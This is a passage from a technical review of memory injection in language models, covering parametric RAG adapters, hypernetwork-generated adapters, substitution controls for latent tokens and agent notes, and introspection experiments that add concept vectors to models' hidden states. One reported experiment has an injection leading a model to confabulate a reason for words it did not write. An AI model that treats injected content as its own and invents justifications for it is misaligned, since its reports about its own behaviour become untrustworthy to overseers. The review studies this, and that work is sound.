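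Experiments that vary which layers use the memory mostly agree with this, but the effects are often small. Lei and colleagues applied δ-mem to 12 of the model's 36 layers at a time. The average score on HotpotQA and LoCoMo was 44.4 with the first 12 layers, 46.7 with the middle 12 and 44.1 with the last 12, compared with 48.0 with all 36. Lei and colleagues suggest that early layers process features that are too local, and that too little computation follows the late layers for the memory to have its full effect.

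The results by question type support this explanation only weakly. Having too few later layers should hurt bridge questions most, because they require using one fact to find another. But on bridge questions, the middle layers scored only 0.2 points higher than the first layers and 2.0 points higher than the last. Their lead came mainly from comparison questions, where they scored 54.9%, compared with 46.3% for the first layers and 48.6% for the last.

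*Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) found even less sensitivity to depth. It added stored corrections, made from a teacher model's feedback, to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B at five depths, ranging from 18 to 2 layers before the output. The best depth, 4 layers before the output, beat the worst by only 2 percentage points. However, these corrections guide the model's reasoning over many tokens rather than supply a missing fact at a single step.

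Generating many tokens also lets the model reason with a fact injected at a late layer. Once the model has written "doctor", it takes that word back in as ordinary input and processes it through every layer before producing the next token. It can then combine the word with other facts, for instance to infer that Mark probably went to medical school, but by then it is reading the fact as text in its own reply. To test whether the model can use the injected vector itself, an experiment would have to ask a question whose first answer token depends on combining the stored fact with another one, and vary the injection layer while keeping the fact the same.

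## Passages turned into weight changes

Software can also store a passage in the model's weights, as an adapter. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieved passages should be stored this way, for a reason much like Wind's. A model's weights, particularly those in the feed-forward blocks, hold most of what it learned in training, while text in the prompt affects only the keys and values it computes for one request. They conclude that a model may never use retrieved text in its prompt as effectively as the knowledge in its weights.

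### From passage to adapter

Their method, parametric RAG, works as follows:

1. The model rewrites each passage in other words and writes three questions about it, with answers. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a bare document can memorise it and still fail to answer questions about it.
2. The software joins the rewritten passage, a question and its answer into one sequence. It trains a LoRA adapter of rank 2 on the feed-forward blocks to predict every token of these sequences, going through them once. Each passage gets its own adapter.
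3. When a question arrives, keyword search finds the three best-matching passages.
4. The software sums their adapters and adds the result to the model's weights. The model then answers from the question alone.

Let $a_{jk}$ be row *k* of passage *j*'s matrix *A*, and $b_{jk}$ column *k* of its matrix *B*. A feed-forward matrix *W* then turns its input *x* into

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\sum_{j}\sum_{k} (a_{jk}\cdot x)\, b_{jk}$$

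The output of the block's last matrix is added to the hidden state. In that matrix, each $b_{jk}$ is a direction the adapter can add, and $a_{jk}\cdot x$ sets how much. Three passages at rank 2 supply six such directions per layer.

This resembles attention over six cached entries, with the *a* vectors as keys and the *b* vectors as values, but without a softmax. The strengths need not sum to one, they can be negative, and they take no weight away from the prompt. The actual cache holds only the question's tokens, so the model cannot attend to the passage. But the adapter changes those tokens' hidden states, and therefore their queries, keys and values from the next layer on. It can thus change which token of the question a head attends to most.

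### Why the first results favoured adapters

With Llama 3 8B, Su and colleagues reported an F1 score on HotpotQA of 22.8 with text, 35.6 with adapters and 45.6 with both. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that match the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer that the model's words cover:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Extra words lower the precision of a correct answer. Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite a news story in which Tamar Braxton fractured her nose. With the story in its prompt, the model answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth". Two of those ten words match the reference answer, so recall is 1, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. With an adapter, the model answered "her nose" and got an F1 of 1.

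Training on short answers teaches a model to give short answers, which raises F1 even if the adapter holds no facts. One of Su and colleagues' own tests also suggests this. They first trained an adapter on 600 question-answer pairs from the benchmarks' training sets, then used it as the starting point for every passage's adapter. The HotpotQA score rose from 35.6 to 45.0, although the pairs included no test questions.

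Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found the same bias in another adapter method. The method scored higher than the model with the text on a measure similar to F1 (63.2 compared with 51.9), but its recall was lower (64% compared with 92%).

Tang and colleagues therefore rescored parametric RAG by asking a larger model whether each response contained the right answer. This judge agreed with human annotators on 96.7% of 300 responses. They also removed worked examples from the prompts and the training data, because the model could learn a particular benchmark's format from them.

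The researchers ran two comparisons. The first used four existing benchmarks, with three passages from keyword search. The second used 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025. Half of these questions ask for a single fact and half require several. The articles came out after the models' training data ended, and the researchers supplied the right passages instead of searching for them, so neither prior knowledge nor bad retrieval could affect the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

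| Information supplied | Llama 3.2 1B, benchmarks | Llama 3.2 1B, news | Qwen2.5-1.5B, benchmarks | Qwen2.5-1.5B, news | Qwen2.5-7B, benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Text | 28.0 | 64.2 | 24.1 | 64.0 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| Trained adapters | 25.6 | 13.5 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| Trained adapters and text | 30.6 | 71.2 | 27.1 | 70.3 | 34.4 | 77.2 |
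| Generated adapters | 21.6 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Generated adapters and text | 28.5 | 66.3 | 25.4 | 69.5 | not tested | not tested |

On the existing benchmarks, adapters still beat retrieved text for the largest model, but retrieved text worked poorly there. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 25.0% to 22.7%.

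On the news questions, adapters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4.5 points, about 8% of the 54 points it gained from text. On the questions that require several facts, adapters raised its score only from 18.0% to 19.0%, while text raised it to 65.7%.

This result comes from a low-compute recipe, though, in which rank-2 adapters see a handful of training sequences once. Weight changes can hold more. Charakorn and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by training an adapter for each passage on 100 generated questions. This reached 65% of the score with text, but took over ten minutes per passage. Training an adapter on the test question itself reached 99%, but that task is easier because the adapter only has to hold one answer.

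### Generated adapters that ignored the passage

The generated adapters in the table come from DyPRAG, a 2025 system that uses a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate an adapter for each passage instead of training one. The hypernetwork takes the model's hidden state at the passage's last token and outputs the adapter's matrices. It is trained to match adapters that were already trained with parametric RAG. Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in average accuracy between the model with these adapters and the model with nothing added.

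To see why, Tang and colleagues compared adapters for passages from the same news article with those for passages from different articles. Trained adapters from the same article were more similar on average, although the two groups overlapped heavily. The generated adapters were all nearly identical, even for unrelated passages. The researchers infer that the hypernetwork outputs a generic question-answering adapter regardless of the passage.

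The high similarity is convincing evidence of this when combined with the news scores. It wouldn't be proof on its own, because a large shared part can hide small differences that carry the content.

The hypernetwork's input may be part of the problem. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) suggests that using only the last hidden state limits the hypernetwork, and Badger could recover only 5% of a passage's tokens from such a vector. But Tang and colleagues found that these hidden states separated related passages from unrelated ones quite clearly, so the hypernetwork apparently failed to carry even the topic into the weight changes.

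### What the late layers show

Tang and colleagues also measured where trained adapters affect the computation. At each layer they converted the hidden state before and after the feed-forward block into probabilities for the next token, using the model's output matrix $W_U$. The parametric knowledge score is the difference between the two:

$$P_n^l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h^{\text{in}}_{n,l}) \,\|\, q(h^{\text{out}}_{n,l})\big), \qquad q(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U\big)$$

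Here *n* is the token and *l* is the layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. A high score means the feed-forward block changed the prediction a lot.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters raised the average score above those of the bare model and the model with text, and adding adapters to text also raised it. The increases were concentrated in the late layers, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the adapters hold high-level information about the document, which guides the final answer.

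The score can't support such a strong conclusion because it measures how far the prediction moves but doesn't identify the cause. An adapter that merely favoured short answers could also raise it. An increase is also unsurprising when the adapters are in the feed-forward blocks, and changes in late layers affect the output probabilities most directly. Computing the score for an adapter trained on general question answering would help to separate these explanations.

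### The generic adapter as a control

Tang and colleagues did use such an adapter in another experiment. They trained it on 400 examples drawn from all the passages' training data, so it learned the task but could hold little about any one passage. They then ran tests with questions that require several facts and supplied the correct passages. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers.

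| Model and test | Generic adapter | Passage adapters | Text | Text and generic adapter | Text and passage adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.7 | 23.3 | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 16.7 | 21.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 24.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 15.7 | 15.0 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
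| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0 | 30.7 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 20.3 | 32.3 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

Adding passage adapters to the text improved accuracy by 6 to 13 points in every row. When the baseline is text plus the generic adapter, the gain nearly disappears for Llama on 2WikiMultihopQA and shrinks for both Qwen models on HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2WikiMultihopQA, text with the generic adapter scored 47.3%, while text with passage adapters scored 40.0%. Tang and colleagues write that text with the generic adapter still falls short of text with passage adapters, but that is not true for this model and dataset.

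Passage adapters still led by 4 to 10 points in four of the six rows, so something specific to the passages probably helps. The news test had no generic adapter, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 69.8% to 77.2% came from practice at answering questions.

The adapters may have been weak alone but useful alongside the text because of how the training sequences were ordered. The answer comes after the rewritten passage, so during training the model can copy it from the passage. The adapter therefore gets practice at reading its own passage, but training does little to make it store the answer, although it must also learn to predict the passage itself. Pairing the correct text with an adapter trained on a different passage would test whether the stored content matters, but Tang and colleagues don't report that condition.

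### Conflicts and irrelevant passages

To test conflicts between a passage and what a model had learned earlier, Tang and colleagues used 900 questions from ConFiQA and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered passage. All three models matched the passage more often with an adapter than with neither adapter nor text, more often still with the passage in the prompt, and most often with both. An adapter trained on a false passage can therefore shift a model away from what it learned earlier, but less reliably than putting the same passage in the prompt.

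The gain in context faithfulness from using both could occur because the adapters weaken the old answer, or because they taught the model to answer from whatever passage it sees. The generic adapter would again have been a useful control.

Tang and colleagues then replaced retrieved passages with random ones. With adapters alone, accuracy declined gradually but never fell below the bare model's, even with three random passages. With both adapters and text, the models did better than with text alone at every level of noise. They conclude that a model can detect and ignore irrelevant knowledge in its adapters.

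A simpler explanation is that these adapters carry little information. If the right adapters add only 4.5 points, compared with 54 for text, the wrong ones can't mislead the model much. An adapter for a random passage has also been trained to answer questions in the same way, which would help keep the score up. Adapters that store more of their passage would test robustness better.

### Newer generators

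Several newer hypernetworks read the whole passage instead of one hidden state. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a separate encoder to read it, while Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026) uses the language model's own hidden states for every token and layer. Charakorn and colleagues trained Doc-to-LoRA on about 900 million tokens of passages, by distillation from the language model when it is given the text. After training, it needed under a second for each new passage.

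On SQuAD, Gemma 2 2B with a Doc-to-LoRA adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when given the text itself, but it reached only about half on two sets of long documents, MultiFieldQA and QASPER. These ratios somewhat overstate how much the adapters help, because the model scores above zero even without the passage.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, appends learned tokens to the passage and collects their hidden states at every layer. A small transformer passes information between these states across layers, and SHINE reshapes the result directly into the adapter's matrices.

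In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (October 2026), Zhong, Wu and colleagues compared both methods with their own generator, CLIK. They retrained all three generators on the same data for Qwen3-4B, with adapters of the same size. CLIK splits the adapter into pieces that attend to each other and to the passage, so that the weights of different layers fit together. Removing the attention between pieces lowered CLIK's average F1 from 30.0 to 11.4.

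| Information supplied | Average F1, six datasets | F1, HotpotQA | Invented facts, % correct | Altered facts, % following the passage | General knowledge kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 20.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Text | 50.4 | 65.2 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 97.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 15.3 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 95.6 |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 22.2 | 54.6 | 39.0 | 95.9 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 28.7 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 96.4 |

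F1 puts the adapters at a disadvantage here because it penalizes extra words. The generators learned from long answers, and their adapters only partly followed the instruction to output just the answer. Doc-to-LoRA could therefore score below the bare model on F1 and still answer 45% of questions about invented facts correctly.

The accuracy columns are more informative. On invented facts, CLIK achieved 73% of the benefit of having the text, far more than the 8% in the news test, though the two tests differ in many ways. When facts were altered, it followed the altered version more often than what it had learned in training. The newer generators have narrowed the gap with text, but text was still better on all six datasets, and by the most on HotpotQA, where adapters recovered less than a fifth of its benefit.

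CLIK's adapters carry passage-specific content. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the output factor of each block's last matrix (the *b* vectors above) with one from another passage, F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 8.1. Replacing the input factor (the *a* vectors) only lowered it to 44.9. Mixing factors from two adapters can break them for other reasons, so the researchers also trained a version that generates only the *b* vectors for each passage and shares everything else. This version kept most of the performance, with an average F1 of 26.4. In that version, the passage mostly determines what the adapter adds to the hidden state, and shared weights determine when. Diaz proposed a similar division between values and keys in trained caches.

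These stronger adapters also allow a fairer test of noise. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with unrelated book chapters, the model scored 12.6 with the chapter as an adapter and 17.5 with it as text. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, an adapter from the wrong passage cut F1 on SQuAD to 7.2, about half the bare model's score. But in a separate test that measured accuracy, the wrong adapter lowered the score only from 18.4% to 17.5%, so much of the drop in F1 may come from longer answers rather than lost knowledge. Adapters can hold a passage's facts and do little harm to other answers, so Tang and colleagues could be right about robustness, even though their own adapters were too weak to show it.

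In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, about twenty times more than the models in earlier work. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapters raised the share of next tokens predicted correctly from 63.4%, for the model without the document, to 84.9%. The model received the correct preceding tokens at each step. The result shows that the method scales, but comparing it with retrieved text would require testing a model that has the document in its prompt.

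### What an adapter costs

Tang and colleagues calculate that Parametric RAG needs about 6.7 MB per passage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so 900 passages take up nearly 6 GB. They add that current servers switch adapters so slowly that the method can take longer than putting the text in the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues report better figures for CLIK. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, an adapter takes up 40.5 MiB and the full key-value cache 288 MiB. With 32 different passages in use at once, the smaller size let the server generate 8,300 tokens per second instead of 5,200. The delay per new question was almost the same, at 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with a stored cache. Making the adapter took over twice as long as making the cache.

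Cutting the cache to 36 MiB with SnapKV, an eviction method, gave an average F1 of 39.4, well above CLIK's 30.0. SnapKV has the advantage of selecting which cache entries to keep after receiving the question, but it must repeat the selection for each new question.

### Several passages at once

Attention can give an irrelevant passage almost no weight, but a sum of adapters has no such step. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FCPRAG*, argue that equal weights let weak or conflicting passages distort the result. They train a small network to choose the weight of each of *N* adapters:

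$$w_i = g\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i/\tau) + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

The network gives passage *i* a score $s_i$ based on the question and the passage. It also sets $\tau$, which controls how sharply the weights favour the highest-scoring passage, and *g*, which moves the weights back towards equal when the scores are unreliable.

Without text in the prompt, average F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 28.1 to 29.9 with Qwen2.5-1.5B but fell from 29.2 to 28.2 with Llama 3.2 1B. The network also learns from how much F1 drops when an adapter is left out, so it may favour adapters that shorten the answer.

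Another approach is to train the generator to combine passages. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks and stacks the matrices of their adapters, which is mathematically the same as summing the adapters. After training with up to eight chunks, it could find a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40 chunks almost every time. Only one chunk is relevant in that task, so it doesn't show that the model can combine facts from several. *Latent Merger* (2026) instead combines the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before any weights are produced. On questions about several documents, this worked better than merging finished adapters.

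### A module that imitates a retriever

Wei, Cao and colleagues, in *MLP Memory*, put a whole collection into one separate network instead of making an adapter for each passage. They train it to imitate a nearest-neighbour retriever, which finds earlier contexts similar to the current one and predicts the words that followed them. At each step, the software blends the two sets of next-token probabilities:

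$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{memory}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

Wei and colleagues report a 12.3% relative improvement on five question-answering benchmarks. They also report that the model answers 2.5 times faster than with RAG. The module learns from the pretraining data, so adding a new document would presumably require more training.

The blend happens after the main model's last layer, so none of its layers can use the memory to work out the next word.

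## Whether the model uses injected content and can tell where it came from

If injecting "Mark is a doctor" into a model improves its answers about Mark, the improvement may have little to do with the fact itself. Training may have taught the model to answer more briefly whenever a memory is present, or the extra vectors may just let it do more computation. Even a model that does use the fact may be unable to report whether it came from the prompt, from training or from an injection.

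Each of these possibilities needs its own test:

- Removal compares the answers with and without the memory, which shows whether the injection does anything.
- Substitution keeps the injection but swaps in the content of another example, say a memory about Anna the pilot. If the answers about Mark stay just as good, the model wasn't using the fact about him.
- Self-report asks the model whether anybody has injected something and, if so, what.

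Removal alone can mislead. The nearly identical adapters that Tang and colleagues examined held little or nothing about the passage, yet they still raised accuracy when added to the text. Substitution splits such a gain into two parts. If *A* is accuracy, then

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{swap}}) + (A_{\text{swap}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Here $A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{swap}}$ is the part of the memory's effect that depends on having the right content, and $A_{\text{swap}} - A_{\text{none}}$ is the part that any memory of that kind would produce. The second part can be negative because a wrong memory can mislead the model.

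The replacement also has to be realistic. Zeros or random noise may disrupt the model simply because they didn't appear in its training. The replacement must also really differ from the original content. This was the weakness of Diaz's key swap, which exchanged keys between trained caches that had started from the same text.

### Latent tokens in visual reasoning

Some of the most thorough substitution tests were done on models that answer questions about images. In latent visual reasoning, the model outputs a start marker, a few continuous vectors called latent tokens, and an end marker before it answers. The latent tokens are the model's own hidden states, fed back in as inputs much like soft tokens. Training pushes them to resemble the encoding of a helpful image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture.

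The model generates these vectors from the current picture and question and uses them immediately, without storing them. The results therefore raise a concern about injected memory but don't test it directly.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise or the encoding of a crop from an unrelated picture, or skipped them by closing the markers immediately. On two benchmarks of visual search and spatial reasoning, at least one replacement for each system kept accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal.

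Some replacements lowered accuracy by themselves. On a third benchmark, replacing the tokens with zeros cut the accuracy of one version of a system called Monet from 76% to 41%, but skipping the tokens altogether gave 78%. The zeros therefore caused the drop, and testing only zeros would have wrongly suggested that the model needed the tokens.

Supplying the correct crop's encoding barely helped either. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because a crop contains nothing that isn't already in the picture, so a model has little reason to learn to use it. To test this, they retrained one of the systems, LanteRn, on two other kinds of data. In the first, they masked the relevant part of the picture, so that only the latent tokens contained it. The second consisted of puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the helpful image showed the rotation. The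 table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the puzzles.

| Latent tokens supplied | Ordinary pictures | Relevant part masked | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct helpful image | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From another example's image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Placeholders, in a model trained with them | 79 | 59 | 34 |

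When the latent tokens held something the model couldn't get elsewhere, swapping them lowered the model's score by 14 points on the masked pictures and 56 on the puzzles. This is more encouraging for memory systems, because a stored fact is usually missing from the prompt. It also suggests that training a model on a benchmark it can answer without the memory will do little to teach it to use the memory.

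The model could use good latent tokens but could not reliably produce them. When it had to generate its own on the puzzles, it scored only 33%. The generated tokens hardly differed from one puzzle to the next, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, separated the vectors from the markers around them. They compared six versions of three systems on four benchmarks. They designed one of the systems, MVH, to put as much visual content into the vectors as possible. MVH's best version averaged 69.7%, a modest gain over the 66.9% averaged by the same base model fine-tuned and trained by reinforcement learning without latent tokens.

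Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Guo and colleagues then moved real vectors from one question's run to another's. The model gave the first question's answer only 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They also blanked the picture and supplied the vectors the model had produced from the original picture. For one version of MVH, this raised accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6%, far short of the 84.5% with the picture, though few examples were suitable for this test.

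The markers had a much larger effect. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them. When they kept only the two markers, with nothing in between, most versions of MVH and of ILVR (another of the systems) still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. The markers seem to trigger a way of answering that the model learned in training. Monet had similar accuracy but depended much less on the markers, so models with similar scores can use different mechanisms.

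A memory system that trains special tokens around its soft tokens, or trains an adapter to read them, could gain accuracy in the same way. Comparing the whole system with the bare model wouldn't show whether this had happened.

### Swapping the notes of a text-based agent

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (September 2026), Luo, Mao and colleagues ran a much cleaner test on memory stored as ordinary text. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent to keep notes in files during long tasks in shopping, software repair, research and building machine-learning models. When the conversation grows too long, the software clears it, and the agent has to continue from its notes.

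The researchers took runs with saved notes and split each into three branches just after the first clearing. One branch kept its notes, another had blank files, and the third received notes of similar length from a different task in the same category. The task's state, the agent, its remaining budget, the random sampling and all other files were the same in every branch.

Blanking the notes lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. By the formula, about four fifths of the benefit depended on notes about the right task. The other 2.6 points might come from advice that suits any task of that kind, or from chance.

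The loss varied a lot between categories. Blanking lowered performance on shopping by 29.4 points, where later purchases depend on requirements and decisions that the agent can no longer see. If the average gives the four categories equal weight, the other three lost an average of about 9 points. Losing notes probably matters less in software repair because the agent can still look at the code it has already changed.

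This design works well because the replacement notes are ordinary notes that the agent can read as easily as its own, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain a drop in success. The test also starts after the agent has done part of the task, so the memory has to supply something specific.

### The same control for latent memory

A limited search found no study that ran this whole test on latent memory in a language model. The closest result is probably from Hardalov and colleagues, who found that, with jointly trained caches, loading only other patients' records was worse than loading none. The content of those caches clearly matters. But they were testing what happens when the search step misses the right cache, and they changed the number of caches as well as their content.

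Researchers have gone further with other kinds of model. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) replaces only the values that a video model reads from its memory, keeping the query, the number of entries, their positions and all earlier computation the same. One replacement is a memory of the wrong scene. Because that changes both the specific object and the general setting, the paper also uses an "identity-free" memory, which has the usual statistics but no information about any particular scene. If the model does nearly as well with this second memory, the exact content contributed little.

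*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that store latent memories of earlier steps. In one condition, it shuffles the numbers within each retrieved vector. In another, it replaces them with random numbers that have the same mean and spread. Both conditions destroy the content without changing which memories are retrieved. Neither substitutes a real memory from another episode, so an effect could come from vectors unlike any the robot's model has seen.

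The equivalent experiment for Mark's profession would be to store Anna's profession in the same way, swap the two memories when the model reads them, and count how often it then calls Mark a pilot, which is Anna's profession. A high count would be better evidence that the model uses what the memory contains than any gain in accuracy.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

A model can cite retrieved text because the passage is in its prompt, but an injected memory adds no passage to cite. Models with trained caches sometimes quoted a document that wasn't in their prompt. To report the source correctly, a model would need some way to detect its own hidden states.

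*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for this ability in nine Claude models, all well behind Anthropic's current ones. To make a steering vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words.

In the basic test, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and ask whether it detects one. A trial counts as a success only if the model says it detects a thought before writing the word for the injected concept, and then names that concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

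The timing rule matters because a model can also learn of an injected thought by reading its own output. In one case, Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that the word was odd.

Lindsey's second experiment bears more directly on the distinction between memory and text. The model reads an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", while Lindsey adds the vector for "bread" at that sentence's tokens. In separate runs, the model is asked either to say what word it is thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Another model matches the word to the closest of ten options, so guessing gives 10%. The repetition counts as correct only if it is exact.

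The score is the share of 50 sentence-concept pairs for which the model gets both the sentence and the concept right. Lindsey plots the scores without listing them, but says that every model scored well above chance and that Opus 4 and 4.1 scored best. The model can therefore hold both the injected concept and the written sentence, and the wording of the question determines which one it reports. Lindsey suggests that different attention heads retrieve the two, perhaps because the text is available in earlier layers than the concept. The result is fragile, since removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse.

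The model can succeed at this task without detecting that anything was injected. If "bread" is active in its hidden states, it may well output "bread" when prompted for a word. The experiment shows that the two kinds of content stay separate enough for the model to use either, but not that the model can identify where each came from.

### Accepting somebody else's words

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an injection can mislead a model about its own behaviour. The model again reads a sentence and has to name a word that comes to mind, but this time the experimenter writes the answer for it, for example "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Normally the model apologises and says it didn't mean to.

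Adding the vector for "bread" to the tokens of the earlier sentence made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often. The model sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. Adding the vector for another random word didn't have a comparable effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector only after the word had appeared. The best layer was slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than in the other two experiments, so the three probably don't all depend on the same mechanism.

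Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier hidden states to decide whether it had intended to say it. A simpler explanation could be that the injection makes the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so "bread" is a reasonable answer and the model doesn't need to consult any earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but copying may use other layers, so this check can't rule out the simpler explanation.

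On either explanation, the injection made the model treat foreign content as its own instead of keeping track of where it came from. If a memory system injects a fact before the model answers, the model might defend that fact in much the same way, although Lindsey tested only single words.

### A concept left in the cache

In Lindsey's basic test, the software keeps adding the vector while the model answers, so the model might be responding to a push that is still going on. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, published in February, removed the push before asking the question. Their procedure, run mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, comes closest to a memory stored in a cache:

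1. The software processes a first message and a fixed reply while adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64.
2. It keeps the resulting key-value cache and stops adding the vector.
3. It appends a question about whether the model detects an injected thought, followed by the start of an answer.
4. The researchers read off the probability that the next word is "yes".

The fixed reply contains no clue, so any difference has to come from the cached keys and values.

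By default, an injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explains how a cache carries earlier states forward and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. They measured how much its choice *Y* reveals about the concept *X* with mutual information:

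$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if the choices are unrelated to the injections and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if each choice identifies the concept. It rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 with it, and reached 1.66 with the best of 24 combinations of wording and background text. With that combination, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". These figures come from a layer near the end of the network, not from the final output.

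How clearly an injection shows up depends on the layer examined. When the researchers converted hidden states into word probabilities at each layer, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last few. A difference that is clear at those layers may therefore not show in the answer a user sees. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Macar and colleagues that may explain part of this. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that switch off the model's default answer of "no". Removing the directions that make the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

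The model could often tell that something was different, but apparently not what had caused the difference. The most telling evidence for this comes from prompts in which the researchers falsely said they had fine-tuned the model's weights, when they had altered its hidden states. With the explanatory document, the model was right 84% of the time under the false description and 70% under the true one, averaged over trials with and without an injection.

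The same document helped Qwen but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A method that depends this much on the prompt would be a poor way to monitor injected memory.

### Noticing an injection without naming it

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately. They repeated the basic test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts, leaving out garbled and off-topic answers.

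At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the remaining answers and Llama in 31.7%. Correct names were much rarer, peaking at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" about three quarters of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly make out the injected concept, one would expect the wrong guesses to be related to it instead.

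Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming without changing detection. In one version, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This increased correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. In another version, they stopped adding the vector once the model began to answer. Detection stayed almost the same, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.

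The timing also fits this pattern. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. It looks as though the model first generates a report that something is there, and the continuing injection then steers its output towards the right word.

This seems to clash with *Latent Introspection*, where the model could often pick the concept with no push. Lederman and Mahowald answer that information about a concept can remain in the cache and affect the choice without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and their results support it, since the concept was easiest to recover under a prompt where the model detected injection no better than chance. Their task is also easier than naming a concept unaided, because the model chooses from a list.

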